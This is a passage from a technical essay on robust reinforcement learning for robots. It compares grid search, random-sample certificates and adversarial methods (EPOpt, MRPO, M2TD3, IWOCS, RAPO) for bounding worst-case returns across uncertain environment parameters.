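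It is unclear whether any published training method uses this margin rule. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade, 2025) describes a related bandit method that reopens cells at random times instead, for rewards that change over time on the interval $[0,1]$. The algorithm discards bins that look poor, but at random moments it starts a "replay", which tests all the bins of a chosen width again. A replay with $2^k$ bins lasts $8^k$ rounds. Short replays with wide bins detect large changes quickly, while detecting small changes takes long replays with narrow bins. Eliminating every bin indicates that the rewards have shifted significantly, so the algorithm then restarts.

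With $S$ significant shifts in $T$ rounds, the regret is at most of order $S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. The algorithm does not require $S$ or any limit on how fast the rewards change as input, so it would avoid having to find $D_j$. But the guarantee assumes that all the reward functions are fixed in advance. In robust training, the next policy depends on which cells the program has just tested, so the theorem does not carry over directly. Random replays would still be a sensible precaution, because they provide fresh rollouts from cells that the policy may have started to neglect.

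## When is random sampling or an adversary better than a grid?

Even a search that splits only the promising cells needs too many rollouts once there are more than a handful of parameters. Two alternatives do not divide $P$. Random sampling tests the policy at parameters drawn from $D$, and an adversary searches for parameters where the policy does badly. Both remain practical with many parameters, but neither can bound the worst-case return as a grid can.

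### What 90 random tests prove

Take a fixed policy and consider the environments in which its return is among the worst fraction $\eta$. One random draw misses them with probability $1-\eta$, so $N$ independent draws include at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-\eta)^N .$$

An engineer who tests the policy in 90 random environments can be 99 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of environments ($\eta=0.05$) have a return below the lowest one found. For $\eta=0.01$, the same confidence takes 459 draws.

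The formula does not depend on the dimension $d$ or on $L_J$, so the return can be discontinuous. The engineer needs only a way to draw from $D$, such as picking robots at random from the production line, and not a formula for it. If the draws come from a slightly wrong distribution $D^e$, the 5 per cent rises by at most the total variation distance between $D$ and $D^e$.

The test does not show how bad the remaining 5 per cent are. Suppose a robot earns 100 almost everywhere but falls and earns 0 in a region with a probability of 1 per cent. All 90 draws miss this region about 40 per cent of the time, and the lowest return found is then 100 although the infimum is 0.

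With a Lipschitz bound, the test can also bound the infimum, but the number of draws needed is then exponential in $d$ again. To guarantee a return within $\varepsilon$ of the worst case, we need a draw within $\varepsilon/L_J$ of a worst parameter. If $D$ is uniform on the unit cube, the probability that a draw lands in this small ball is the ball's volume, which is proportional to $(\varepsilon/L_J)^d$. If the worst parameter is in a corner of the cube, only $1/2^d$ of the ball lies inside. The table gives the number of tests for $\varepsilon=L_J/20$, with 99 per cent confidence for the random draws.

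| Number of parameters | Grid of cubes | Random, worst case in the interior | Random, worst case in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 44 | 90 |
| 2 | 225 | 585 | 2,344 |
| 4 | 160,000 | about 149,000 | about 2.4 million |
| 7 | 10.5 billion | 1.2 billion | 160 billion |

Random sampling looks competitive in high dimension when the worst case is in the interior, but all the numbers in the bottom row are impractical. Corners also matter in practice, because the worst robot is often the heaviest one on the most slippery floor. A grid that includes the extreme values finds this robot immediately.

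Random sampling has an advantage over a grid for the average objective when there are more than a few parameters. The standard error of an average over $N$ random environments is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, whatever the number of parameters. With $d$ parameters, a grid of $n$ cells has an error bound proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, or $n^{-2/d}$ if the representatives are central and the return has bounded curvature. Random sampling therefore has the better rate with more than two parameters, or more than four in the second case. If returns lie between 0 and 100, the standard error with 10,000 draws is at most 0.5. With seven parameters, a grid of 10,000 cells has fewer than four intervals per parameter. CVaR behaves like the average but needs more draws when the fraction $\beta$ is small.

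### When training has already used the samples

The formula assumes that the policy does not depend on the draws. Training breaks this assumption by selecting a policy for its performance on those draws. The selected policy may do badly everywhere else, like the policies that earned 100 at every grid representative.

One remedy is to require a guarantee that holds for every available policy at once. With $M$ policies, the probability that the draws mislead us about at least one is at most $M(1-\eta)^N$. A million policies would take only 360 draws at the same $\eta$ and confidence. But a small network with 5,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent $2^{160{,}000}$ policies, which would take about 2.2 million draws.

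Calafiore and Campi's scenario approach does better for convex problems. Suppose we draw $N$ parameters and choose the policy that maximises the lowest return over the draws, and suppose the return is a concave function of the policy's weights. Let $n$ be the number of variables, counting the weights and the lowest return itself. At most $n$ of the draws determine the solution, and removing any other draw leaves it unchanged. If we draw one more parameter, the policy's return there can be below the lowest return over the first $N$ draws only if the new draw is one of the at most $n$ that determine the solution for all $N+1$. On average over the first $N$ draws, the probability of this is at most $n/(N+1)$.

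Campi and Garatti proved a sharper version in 2008. The probability that more than a fraction $\eta$ of environments fall below the promised return is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom Ni\eta^i(1-\eta)^{N-i}.$$

For $n=1$ this is $(1-\eta)^N$, the formula for a fixed policy. For $\eta=0.05$ and 99 per cent confidence, ten variables require about 370 draws and 5,000 variables require about 103,000. The number of draws still doesn't depend on the number of environment parameters, but it does depend on the number of policy weights.

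The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their return is not concave in their weights. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) cites a 2018 extension to nonconvex problems by Campi, Garatti and Ramponi. The extension's guarantee depends on how many draws determine the solution, which is counted after the optimisation. When a network trains on all the draws, every draw may affect the final weights, in which case the bound gives no useful guarantee.

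### Certificates from fresh environments

The simplest solution is to keep some environments out of training. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, sample 600 environments, train on half and verify the policy on the other half. The policy does not depend on the verification environments, so it counts as fixed, however it was trained.

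Their setting has a further difficulty. The program does not know the transition probabilities of any sampled environment and has to estimate them from trajectories:

1. In each verification environment, count how often each action leads from one state to another.
2. Turn the counts into an interval for every transition probability, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true values with a probability of at least 0.9999.
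3. Compute the policy's lowest possible return over these intervals.
4. Take the lowest of these bounds over all verification environments as the guaranteed return.

With 300 environments, some of the bounds may be wrong. Requiring all of them to be right would lower the confidence too much, so the theorem allows for a few wrong ones and raises the risk slightly. The risk is the probability that a new environment's return is below the guaranteed return.

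At 99 per cent confidence, 300 verification environments give a risk of at most 0.027, and 150 give at most 0.055. If the returns were known exactly, the basic formula would give 0.015 and 0.030. The 0.027 bound is the same for benchmarks with 1, 2 and 15 parameters, which a grid could not achieve. In the 15-parameter benchmark, a drone must reach a target in uncertain weather without hitting an obstacle. The guaranteed success probability was 0.710, and the policy did worse than this in 0.3 per cent of 1,000 new environments.

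An engineer can also discard the worst verification results to promise a higher return at a higher risk. Discarding five of the 300 results raises the risk bound to 0.052, and discarding ten raises it to 0.075. For the drone, the measured risks were 0.023 and 0.057, respectively.

Computing these certificates took up to a million trajectories per environment, and the benchmarks have finitely many states, between 7 and about 81,000. The theorem holds for any valid lower bound on the return, so it could also apply to a robot simulator. If returns lie between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound 6.8 below the average of 1,000 rollouts, with the same confidence of 0.9999. 300 environments would need 300,000 rollouts, run once at the end of training.

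The verification set is valid only if nobody has used its results to improve the policy. An engineer who tests ten policies on the same set and keeps the best has to correct for that selection. With exact returns, the correction raises the number of environments needed for $\eta=0.05$ from 90 to 135.

### Training on random samples: EPOpt and MRPO

EPOpt, the method of Rajeswaran and colleagues, trains directly for CVaR. In each iteration it draws a batch of environments, runs the policy in each and updates the policy using only the trajectories with the lowest returns. *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2021) ran EPOpt with 100 environments per iteration, one trajectory in each, and kept the worst 10 per cent, so each update used ten trajectories and discarded 90. A failure region with a probability of 1 per cent contributes one trajectory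 to the batch on average, and none in about 37 per cent of iterations.

MRPO, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, tries to learn from good environments as well. It starts from a lower bound on the worst-case return. Let $p_w$ be the worst environment for policy $\pi$, $r_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward and $Q$ any distribution on $P$. If the policy stays fixed, their bound is

$$J(\pi,p_w)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\big[J(\pi,p)\big]-\frac{2\,r_{\max}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{tv}(p_w,p)\big],$$

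where $\mathrm{tv}(p_w,p)$ measures how far apart the next-state distributions of the two environments are in total variation, along trajectories in $p_w$. For a changing policy there is another penalty, for the size of the update. The coefficient is the one from the total variation formula for $L_J$, with the reward range equal to $2r_{\max}$.

In practice, the program replaces the total variation distance with the distance between parameters. Each iteration has four steps:

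1. Draw 100 environments uniformly and run one trajectory in each.
2. Find the environment $p_w$ with the lowest return.
3. Give each environment the score $\hat J(\pi,p)-\kappa\,\|p-p_w\|$.
4. Update the policy with PPO on the environments whose score is at least that of $p_w$.

The experiments use the worst 10 per cent of environments in place of the single worst one.

The replacement assumes that the dynamics, rather than the return, are Lipschitz. For every state and action, the probability of each next state may change by at most $L_p\|p-p_w\|$. Summing over next states bounds the total variation distance. The derivation assumes a finite set of states, so this works, but the constant in the bound grows with the number of states. The Lipschitz assumption fails for deterministic robot simulators, for the same reason that their $L_{TV}$ is infinite.

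The selection rule would also leave almost nothing but $p_w$ to train on if $\kappa$ were a valid bound on how fast the return can change. The penalty at $p_w$ is zero, so an environment passes only if its return exceeds the worst one by at least $\kappa$ times its distance from $p_w$, and under a valid bound no return could exceed the worst by more than this. Jiang et al. note that the theoretical coefficient would make the training set very small. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 19,800 for rewards of size 1. They therefore combine it with $L_p$ into a single $\kappa$ that they tune by hand. On Hopper they tried values from 5 to 60, and the smallest gave the best average return while the largest gave the best worst-tenth return. So $\kappa$ controls how cautious the training is, but $L_p$ gives the practical algorithm no guarantee.

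The theory also guarantees that the worst-case return never falls from one iteration to the next, provided that the worst environments of successive iterations have similar returns. This condition may fail when an update creates a new weakness elsewhere in $P$.

Over four random seeds, MRPO had a higher return than EPOpt in the worst tenth of sampled environments on five of six tasks (2048 against 1440 on Hopper, for instance). EPOpt was slightly ahead on the inverted double pendulum (5450 against 5137), but the spread was more than 1400 for both. On Half Cheetah, EPOpt's return in the worst tenth was 1279, well below the 1883 of plain domain randomisation, even though EPOpt trains for exactly this score. Discarding nine tenths of the data may have hurt EPOpt more than focusing on bad environments helped it.

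### Moving the worst parameter downhill: M2TD3

Random draws rarely land in a small failure region. An adversary can move towards one if it knows in which direction the return falls. Tanabe and colleagues obtain this direction from the critic, the network that estimates future returns. In their algorithm M2TD3, the critic $Q(s,a,p)$ takes the environment parameter as an input, so the program can differentiate it with respect to $p$. The algorithm keeps a short list of candidates for the worst parameter, usually five, and repeats these steps:

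1. Choose $p$ for the next episode, at first uniformly and later close to one of the candidates, and store every transition together with its $p$.
2. Train the critic on a batch of stored transitions.
3. At regular intervals, find the candidate with the lowest estimated return. Change the policy to raise this estimate and move the candidate to lower it.
4. Replace a candidate with a random parameter if it is too close to another one or is rarely the lowest.

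An adversary's main advantage over a grid is that it can search for the worst environment without any rollouts beyond those used for training. With three parameters, Tanabe et al. trained for 5 million simulation steps. They then measured the worst case by running 30 episodes at each of 1,000 grid points. At 1,000 steps per episode, evaluating a single policy this way takes up to 30 million steps, six times as many as the training.

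M2TD3 had a higher worst return on these test grids than domain randomisation on 13 of 19 tasks. It scored 822 against 318 on the inverted pendulum with one uncertain parameter, and 4,130 against 1,640 on Ant with two. Domain randomisation did better on the other six tasks, including Small HalfCheetah 1, where it scored 6,760 against 5,270. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimising a worst case is generally less stable than optimising an average.

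The downhill search can get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the worst case, so the number of candidates matters. On the inverted pendulum, the worst return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The pendulum has only one parameter, and its test grid also has ten points. Covering seven parameters as densely would take ten million candidates.

After the early phase, most episodes use parameters near the current candidates, so the critic has little data elsewhere and can be wrong there. Its estimate for a given $p$ also averages over states from many environments, so it can differ from the true return at $p$ even if every value $Q(s,a,p)$ is correct.

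Training against an adversary can cycle. The policy adapts to one bad environment and becomes weak in another, then the adversary moves there and the policy follows. Tanabe and colleagues illustrate this with the function $y^2-x^2+cxy$, which one player maximises over $x$ and the other minimises over $y$. If each fully optimises in turn, $x$ becomes $cy/2$ and then $y$ becomes $-cx/2$. For $c>2$, $x$ and $y$ grow without limit, although the solution is $x=y=0$. Small simultaneous steps, which M2TD3 uses, converge in this example but can still fail when the return is not convex in $p$.

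### Adding one worst environment at a time: IWOCS

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, separate the two searches. Their method IWOCS, short for incremental worst-case search, builds a finite list of environments like a grid, but chooses each one for being the worst so far:

1. Train a policy for one starting environment alone and store its action values $Q_0(s,a)$.
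2. In every state, choose the action with the highest value of $\min_jQ_j(s,a)$, where $j$ runs over the environments on the list.
3. Search $P$ for the environment where this combined policy has the lowest return.
4. Stop if that return matches the predicted one. Otherwise train a new policy for that environment alone, add its values to the list and go back to step 2.

Each training run is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed environment, so the policy does not have to chase a moving adversary.

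The theoretical justification requires rectangularity. Under that assumption, the best worst-case return equals the lowest of the best returns in the individual environments. With a single hidden $p$, this can be false. In the earlier example with reward $1-|a-p|$, an agent that knows $p$ earns 1 per step in every environment, but without knowing $p$ no fixed action guarantees more than 0.5. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a list containing $p=0$ and $p=1$, the rule in step 2 correctly picks $a=0.5$ but predicts a return of 9.5, when the true worst-case return is 5. The prediction is too high because each $Q_j$ is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly for $p_j$ from the next step on.

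The version for robots has a more serious weakness because it compares only the stored policies instead of searching over all actions. It applies the policy whose own environment looks worst. In this example the stored policies choose 0 and 1, so the compromise of 0.5 is not available, and each policy earns nothing in the other's environment.

Zouitine and colleagues prove that the predicted values decrease and therefore converge, but not necessarily to the right value. The method can also stop early if the search returns an environment that is already on the list. On Humanoid Standup, this happened after the first addition in four of ten runs, with the worst return still at its initial 56,700. For those runs, the paper lists returns of 138,000 to 158,000 for the new policy in the same environment where the combined policy then scored 56,700. Possibly the combined policy often does not use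 the new policy where it is needed.

The robot version searches for the worst environment with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tests a group of parameter settings and shifts the group towards the worst ones. A variant searches a plain grid instead. The scores below are the worst returns on test grids, scaled so that ordinary training in the default environment scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Task | IWOCS with CMA-ES | IWOCS with grid search |
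|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 parameters | 6.34 | 6.52 |
| Inverted pendulum, 2 parameters | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Walker, 3 parameters | 2.10 | 2.33 |
| Half Cheetah, 3 parameters | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Ant, 2 parameters | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| Average of 11 tasks | 1.88 | 2.04 |

A few tasks dominate the averages, and the median for CMA-ES is only 1.12. Zouitine et al. attribute the result on Ant to the wide range of masses and frictions, since an ant with almost no mass and friction moves chaotically. The comparison with M2TD3 is also not entirely fair, because IWOCS trains with a different base algorithm, SAC, and the shared budget of 4 or 5 million steps covers only policy training, so it does not appear to count the rollouts for the worst-case searches.

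The grid search scored higher than CMA-ES on nine of the eleven tasks and lower on one. So with two or three parameters, a grid is at least as good as an adaptive search at finding the worst environment. The grid search may have had an advantage because the final test also uses a grid. Zouitine and colleagues warn that the grid variant will not scale to higher dimensions.

### A comparison from 2026

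*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) combines random sampling with an adversary. Its method, RAPO, uses $K$ simulators with different parameters. It gives each simulator a score $h$, the critic's average value after a single step, and a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta h}$. RAPO uses the largest $\beta$ that keeps the KL divergence from the original weights within a limit. A second adversary shifts probability towards next states with low value within the episode.

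The RAPO paper objects that in methods with a finite set of environments, the worst case may lie between the sampled ones. A grid without a bound on $L_J$ has the same weakness. The paper claims that for RAPO "robustness is guaranteed beyond the finite set of sampled environments", but this seems doubtful. A distribution has infinite KL divergence from the reference distribution if it allows an outcome that the reference rules out. From a given state and action, $K$ deterministic simulators lead to at most $K$ next states. A robot whose mass lies between those of two simulated robots generally reaches a different state, so it is outside the set that RAPO protects against.

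The result for large ensembles is more useful. As $K$ grows, the error of the reweighted objective falls like $1/\sqrt K$, and $d$ does not appear in the exponent. This is because the KL limit stops the adversary from putting all the weight on a tiny region, so the objective behaves like an average rather than an infimum.

In one experiment, a quadrotor carried a load on a cable along a set path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The test used a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and stronger disturbances.

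| Method | Tracking error in the test (cm) | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, without randomisation | 18.2 | 40% |
| RARL | 15.2 | 25% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 13.9 | 16% |
| RAPO | 9.4 | 0% |

RARL trains the policy against a second agent that disturbs the robot. The tracking error excludes episodes with a crash, which makes methods that crash often look better. Kim and Sreenath base the crash rates on 20 episodes, but a single set of 20 cannot give a rate of 12 or 16 per cent. If RAPO had no crashes in 20 independent episodes, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, according to the formula for random tests.

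The test environment is outside the training range, so no method in this section has a guarantee there. In the main experiment, on a simulated walking robot, RAPO did about as well as PPO within the training range and better than all four baselines outside it. But this experiment changes mass, inertia, friction and motor strength one at a time, so it can't detect failures that occur only when the robot is heavy and the floor is slippery. The baselines didn't include M2TD3 or IWOCS, so it is unclear whether RAPO finds bad environments better than they do.

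### The methods side by side

| Method | Effect of the dimension $d$ | Guarantee | Rollouts | Reliance on $L_J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | Cells grow like $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ | Worst case to within $L_J\delta$, plus sampling error | At least one per cell and update | Determines the cell size |
| Random test of a finished policy | None | At most a fraction $\eta$ of environments is worse, with chosen confidence | 90 environments for $\eta=0.05$, only after training | None |
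| EPOpt | None on the cost; small failure regions go unnoticed | None for the trained policy | 100 per update, 10 of them used | None |
| MRPO | As for EPOpt | Lost in the practical version | 100 per update | Replaced by the tuned $\kappa$ |
| M2TD3 | More room for local minima | None | No extra ones for the search | None, but the critic must be accurate |
| IWOCS | Harder search; exponential with a grid | Converges, possibly to the wrong value | A training run and a search per added environment | None |
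| RAPO | None in the stated $1/\sqrt K$ rate | For a reweighted average, not the worst case | One step in each of $K$ simulators for the weights | None |

A grid is the best choice for one or two parameters, and perhaps three, if a believable $L_J$ exists and the worst case itself matters. With more parameters, an adversary is better for finding failures during training, and random tests are better for checking the result.

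An engineer can use random sampling to check an adversary's result. Suppose the lowest return the adversary finds is $m$. If 90 environments then sampled at random all have returns of at least $m$, the engineer can be 99 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of environments have returns below $m$. A single return below $m$ shows that the adversary did not find the worst environment.

A grid can also cover just the parameters that matter most. If density and friction are the critical ones among a robot's ten parameters, an engineer can use a 10 × 10 grid for these two and draw the other eight at random. With 180 draws at each grid point, or 18,000 in total, the engineer can be 99 per cent confident that at every grid point, at most 5 per cent of the settings of the other eight parameters give a return below the lowest return found there.
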